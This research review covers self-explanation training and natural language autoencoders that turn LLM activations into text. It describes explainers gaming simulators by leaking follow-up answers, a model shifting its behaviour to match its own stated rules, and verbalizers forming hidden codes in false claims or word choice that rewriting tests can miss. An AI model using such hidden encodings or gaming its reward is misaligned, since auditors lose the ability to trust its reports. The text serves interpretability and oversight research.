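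In earlier attempts, the rules often became general principles such as "be safe", which fit almost any response. Pres and colleagues therefore used broader categories that didn't overlap, required concrete criteria and added the jury. These changes work only if the model sometimes refuses. Qwen3 8B complied with nearly everything in the training data, so a vague rule could score as well as a precise one, and the model's rules gained little predictive value.

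### Answering the follow-up in advance

If an explainer can predict the follow-up question, it can put the model's answer in its explanation. Suppose the follow-up questions always come from a known list of 20 yes-or-no questions. An explanation that stated the model's answers to all 20 would get a perfect score without giving a reason for any of them, and it would not help anyone predict the model's answer to a question outside the list.

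Training on cues comes close to this by design, because the follow-up is always the same question without the cue. Hase and Potts instruct the rewriting model to begin with a strong case for the answer it gave without the cue, then state that it is changing its answer because of the cue. In one example, a trained model's explanation described eating a husband's doughnut as wrong, gave "Yes" as the answer it would have chosen, and then switched to "No" to agree with the user. To predict the answer without the cue, the simulator only has to copy the "Yes" from the explanation.

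Here the leaked answer is also what a reader wants to know, since it shows that the user's opinion changed the model's answer. The account of how that happened is less certain. The training rewards a correct statement about what the model would have answered, regardless of how it reached the answer it gave, so the model may never have settled on "Yes" before deferring.

A clearer case appeared when Hase and Potts put the cue in the follow-up instead of the original question. The trained model began to describe how it would react to a cue that wasn't in the original question. It had to guess which cue to discuss, and its explanation didn't help when it guessed wrong. Explainers have therefore tried to answer expected follow-ups, with limited success. A model that covers every training cue in every explanation remains hypothetical, but the reward has no length penalty to discourage this. Reinforcement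 learning without rewriting did lengthen the reasoning from an average of 137 words to 187, though the model was not necessarily listing answers.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether an explanation gives a good reason or anticipates the answer to a follow-up question. One question was whether it made sense to stop taking a son camping because he *could* swim. After training, the model added in its reasoning that being unable to swim wouldn't matter either. The follow-up was about a son who could *not* swim. The added remark answers the follow-up almost directly, but it is also a sensible general point about camping. Testing the model on kinds of follow-up that were absent from training would help to tell these apart. By that standard the results are mixed, since the skill transferred to new cues but not between cues and model-written follow-ups.

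### Making the behaviour easier to predict

A model that explains its own answers can change those answers to fit the explanation. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This rule would predict the model's refusals perfectly, but it would be a poor way for the model to behave.

Their experiment with coins shows how strong this incentive could be. Llama learned to produce flips of 100 named coins with different biases, and then trained to state the biases of 40 coins whose values it had never seen written down. For h heads and t tails, a stated probability p of heads earned

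(h log p + t log(1 − p)) / (h + t)

This score is highest when p equals the share of heads in the model's own flips, so the model does best by reporting its bias honestly, as long as the flips stay the same. On these coins, the R² between stated and actual biases rose from −0.23 to 0.65. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than giving the average for every coin. On ten coins left out of this training, R² reached 0.64.

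But an accurate description of a fair coin scores only −0.69, while an accurate description of a coin that always lands heads scores 0. If training could also change the flips, the highest score would come from making every coin predictable. Pres and colleagues penalized changes to the flips, so this remained only a possibility.

An extra reward for engaging with requests, along with continued training on ordinary instructions, guarded against the extreme case of a model that claims to refuse everything and does. Milder forms still occurred. Training Llama's responses to fit its rules raised Gemini's accuracy *without* the rule from 73.0% to 78.5%. The normalized gain fell to −0.29, so reading the rule reduced accuracy to roughly 72%. Llama had moved towards the cautious behaviour that anyone would expect of it. The change was intentional here, and it cut the success rate of harmful requests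 on a standard safety test from 15% to 0.5%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%.

The answer-only simulator's accuracy on everyday ethics and law rose through a similar effect, though this time no one intended it. Hase and Potts also found that the weight affected how often cues changed the model's answers. Reasoning can usually affect the simulator's accuracy only when a cue has changed the answer, since the simulator rarely expects that from the answer alone. A larger weight therefore rewards the model for being swayed as well as for admitting it, and could make cues more influential, while a smaller weight could make them less influential. At a weight of 5, the rate stayed roughly constant in the larger models.

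## Natural language autoencoders: text trained to reconstruct activations

Hase and Potts kept their simulator fixed while they trained the explanations. Natural language autoencoders, a 2026 method for reading a language model's internal state, instead train two parts together, as L2X does with its selector and predictor. One part describes the activations in a few paragraphs of English, and the other reconstructs the activations from that text.

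When a language model processes text, each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called an activation. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the list has 3,584 entries. Activations hold information the model has computed so far, such as the topic of the text or a likely next word, but people can't read them directly.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at the AI company Anthropic for turning activations into text. A natural language autoencoder has two parts. The verbalizer, which is the explainer here, receives one activation and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor predicts the activation from the description alone. Chalnev independently arrived at nearly the same design in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*.

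### Training the writer and the reader

Both parts start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer's prompt contains the activation in the place where the numbers for an ordinary word would go. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation, and a learned linear map turns its final state into the reconstruction. Training minimizes

E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ]

where h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the verbalizer's text, and R(z) is the reconstruction. The fidelity score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

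FVE = 1 − E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ] / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

An ordinary language model has never received an activation as input, so an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reads the text leading up to each activation and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. After this training, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

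The next stage is reinforcement learning, which does not use the summaries. In the open versions, the verbalizer writes several texts for each activation, and training makes those with a smaller reconstruction error more likely. The reconstructor learns from the same texts by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting far from the style it learned in the supervised stage. The finished autoencoders reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

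The texts have led to discoveries that other evidence confirmed. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbalizer's text mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and the researchers later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

### What a code would carry

The feedback loop that made one pixel stand for a seven could also arise here, for instance from a slight tendency to write "large" instead of "big" for one kind of activation. The objective does not require the text to be readable or its meaning to relate to the activation.

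An activation has thousands of entries, so encoding it takes far more room than encoding ten digits, but English text has plenty of room. The order of five paragraphs can encode 120 different messages, and fifty choices between two synonyms can encode about a quadrillion.

The text is supposed to convey the activation, so revealing the target is not a fault here. The problem would be text that conveys the activation through something other than the ordinary meaning of its words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw something like this in early experiments without the supervised stage, when some verbalizers began producing garbled text while the FVE rose.

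### The rewriting test

If an explanation's exact wording carries information, a rewrite that preserves the meaning should destroy that information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, then gave the results to the reconstructor. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training. Compressing an explanation to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but that also removes content. They found little evidence of hidden messages, though they think enough optimization pressure would likely produce them eventually.

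*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports a similar test on the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Its score is the cosine similarity between the activation and its reconstruction, rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect match is 1.

| Change to the explanation | Score | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Function words masked | 0.72 | 85% |
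| Synonyms substituted | 0.70 | 83% |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 | 37% |
| Content words masked | 0.04 | 4% |

The 11% lost to paraphrase could come from a small code, imperfect paraphrases, or a reconstructor adapted to one style of writing.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) measured how far rewriting an explanation moves the reconstruction, as a share of the distance to the reconstruction from another conversation's explanation. The median rewrite moved it 2.1% of that distance, and shuffling the words moved it 15.2%. However, 5% of the rewrites moved it more than 25%, although they were supposed to keep every claim. The rewriting model was also a version of Qwen2.5-7B, so it may share some wording patterns with the verbalizer and reconstructor, as Denamganaï acknowledges.

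### Invented details

Verbalizers' explanations often include invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. During reinforcement learning, the fidelity score (FVE) about doubled while the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, so fidelity can rise substantially without the explanations becoming more truthful.

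They also deleted claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the passage worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. These differences held on average but were noisy in individual texts.

Another experiment tested whether the reconstructor responds to the ordinary meanings of words. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", and the verbalizer's text at the line break mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbit in the text to a mouse, and changed the related rhymes and mentions of carrots as well. They then reconstructed activations from the original and edited texts and added the difference between them to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house". That result would be unlikely if the text were an arbitrary code,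 although the experiment tests only one word and its associations.

### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto looked at individual claims more systematically. A language model replaces one claim with a false alternative and leaves everything else alone. The claim counts as grounded if

score(z) − score(z with the claim flipped) > τ

where τ is a small threshold. Among 1,517 specific claims from the Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer, only 2.1% were grounded with τ at 0.05. A threshold of 0.02 gave 4.2%, and 0.10 gave 1.6%.

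Many details seem to be missing from the activation. Dingeto trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to read facts from it. After correction for chance, the probes recovered specific facts about 6% of the time and the general topic about 18%. These figures probably understate how often the activation contains this information, because a related check recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The reconstruction seems to depend mostly on the gist, so the verbalizer can get the details wrong without making the reconstruction much worse.

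A second experiment used tiny models trained on stories with a fixed template, so Dingeto knew exactly what was true. Each story fills in a name, a place and an object, then an activity and an ending. The activation comes from a point after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending.

In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer described her as being at a market with a mirror and going on to paint, yet the reconstruction scored 0.94. Flipping "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.14, while flipping the one true detail, "Mia", lowered it by 0.01. The activation was recorded before the story mentioned her activity, so "paint" couldn't have been a report of it and was encoding other information.

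Codes of this kind developed in all five runs of standard training, even though the verbalizers had started from correct descriptions. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on the verbalizer's texts, a check similar to the one EVAL-X provides for masks. In the slots with codes, the share of grounded words fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded.

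### What survives a rewrite

A good paraphrase preserves false claims along with true ones. In a French translation of Mia's story, she still has a mirror at a market. If the reconstructor has learned that "mirror" stands for a compass, the code will survive translation, reordering and most paraphrasing. The rewriting test therefore misses nearly all codes made of false claims, though it is good at catching codes made of synonyms or paragraph order.

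It would also miss a code based on which true details the verbalizer chooses to mention. For example, a verbalizer could mention a document's date for one kind of activation and its author for another, and every rewrite would keep the signal. This is the text version of the mask codes from joint training.

The reconstructor may also pass the test because its output hardly changes when details do. In one of Denamganaï's examples, the rewriting model changed only "trademark" to "copyright" in the explanation. On average, changing one claim increased the angle between reconstruction and activation by 0.06 degrees, while light paraphrases that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. A small loss after paraphrasing therefore doesn't show that the reconstructor was using the meaning of each claim.

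There is fairly good evidence that the released autoencoders don't use a code in the exact wording, but less evidence about codes in false claims. Very few of the Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer's claims affect its score, so such a code seems unlikely to carry much information, but the flipping test isn't sensitive enough to settle the question. The related false claims that helped reconstruction in Anthropic's deletion test could be a code or just convey the right topic.

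Swapping in a separately trained reconstructor could help tell these apart, but Dingeto reports that swap only for the toy stories. The template used there may also make codes unusually easy to develop, because it requires the verbalizer to fill in an activity and an ending it can't know, which leaves those words free to encode something else.

### Changing the model instead of the reader

Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, trains the model under study so that its activations are easier to read. During the model's own training, it adds small linear classifiers that must predict chosen content from the activation:

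total loss = language-modelling loss + w × classifiers' loss

The weight w sets how much the second task counts. In the toy stories, new verbalizers then stated the chosen content correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared in any of the five runs. The language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001.

The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. With RECAP, 44% of the context words the verbalizer stated were true, compared with 6% without it. But the share of grounded words still exceeded the share of true words by 33 points, down from 42. Dingeto argues that codes can't form under RECAP because the classifiers read the activation directly. This holds for the classifiers, but the verbalizer and reconstructor still train together on the same objective as before.

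RECAP also covers only content that someone chose in advance, and most of its effect on Pythia disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers. Its most practical benefit may be helping auditors check the verbalizer. A separate probe distinguished the verbalizer's true claims from its false ones with an AUROC of 0.965 with RECAP, compared with 0.823 without RECAP.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

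Even a text free of codes might not explain anything. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a text saying that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough to identify the activation. If so, deleting the second half, or replacing it with a false purpose such as guessing the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the edit changed the reconstruction.

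They contrast this with tests that intervene on the model. Earlier researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found an internal feature for Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. A wrong account of what the feature did would have failed that test. The rabbit experiment is also an intervention, but Šekrst and Geld reply that the confirmation there came from the model's changed behaviour, not from the reconstruction score.

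They also reinterpret the deletion results. True claims helped most, followed by related false claims and then unrelated ones, as expected if the score rewards closeness to the topic. That reading is plausible, but a score that loosely tracked truth would give the same order, because a related false claim usually gets the topic right.

Denamganaï tested the distinction by comparing how closely the reconstructor could recover an activation from each of two explanations. The verbalizer's own explanation gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons with explanations of other conversations. Compared with copies of itself in which one claim had been made false, it did so only 60.2% of the time (95% interval 47% to 73%).

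The experiment depends on the verbalizer's original text being true. If the verbalizer invented the original claim, the comparison was between two false claims, and a result near 50% would not indicate a flaw in the reconstructor. Verbalizers often invent details, so this could account for part of the poor result. The test also covered only claims about the conversation. Claims about what the model intends matter most to an auditor, but they are much harder to check.

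### Longer training on Qwen3-8B

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked a range of abilities over 500 rounds of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B. (Mossing also worked on the original method.) Scores on every evaluation improved in the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the texts became less informative about when a book was written and how the model solved a mathematics problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace useful information with whatever helps reconstruction more.

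The task in one evaluation was to determine whether a misleading hint had caused the model's wrong answer, which comes close to giving an explanation in Šekrst and Geld's sense. Results didn't change with training after round 100 or with any of the changes the researchers made to the method. The researchers think a single activation may hold little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

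They also tried rewarding accuracy directly, using a language model to check the claims against the text. When they used this reward throughout training, it reduced false claims mainly by making the generated texts vague. For example, an announcement by a Korean language programme became an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". Adding the reward only for 50 extra rounds at the end made the claims more accurate with little increase in vagueness.

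### Whether the verbalizer only rewrites nearby text

A verbalizer might recover the words near the activation and restate them, producing sensible text that gives an auditor nothing they couldn't get from the transcript. This objection comes from work on activation oracles, which are related models that answer questions about activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls the problem text inversion and attributes many of the oracles' apparent successes to it. Much of the oracles' training consists of predicting words near the activation, which gives them a lot of practice at recovering text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) also describes text inversion as an obstacle to evaluating them.

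Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the verbalizers in natural language autoencoders sometimes quote the input, but can't copy all of it, because the texts are limited to under 500 tokens and the inputs are longer. A short quotation may still be enough to reconstruct much of the activation. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of the input, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. Their autoencoder that reads 12 neighbouring activations reached about 0.8, and its texts quoted 11.2 consecutive tokens on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version.

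However, Qwen3-8B was usually better at inferring a writer's native language, or a book's period, from the verbalizer's texts than from the document itself. Restating nearby words wouldn't normally help with that. But Claude Opus 4.8 identified both from the document alone, so the clues were there, and a verbalizer that had recovered some of the words could have drawn the same inference.

The most convincing evidence against text inversion comes from models whose secrets don't appear in the text. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina et al., 2026) applied the original verbalizers, unchanged, to fine-tuned copies of four models. Each copy was trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. On identical prompts, the verbalizer named the copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another copy's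 word at no more than 2.8%. Text inversion can't explain this difference, because the text was the same.

A private code can't explain it either, since the verbalizers had never trained on these copies and named the words in plain English. The information must have come from the activations. But even though fine-tuning had made each secret word unusually prominent in the model, the verbalizer named it at no more than a quarter of the positions. An ordinary thought that the model doesn't state may be harder to recover.
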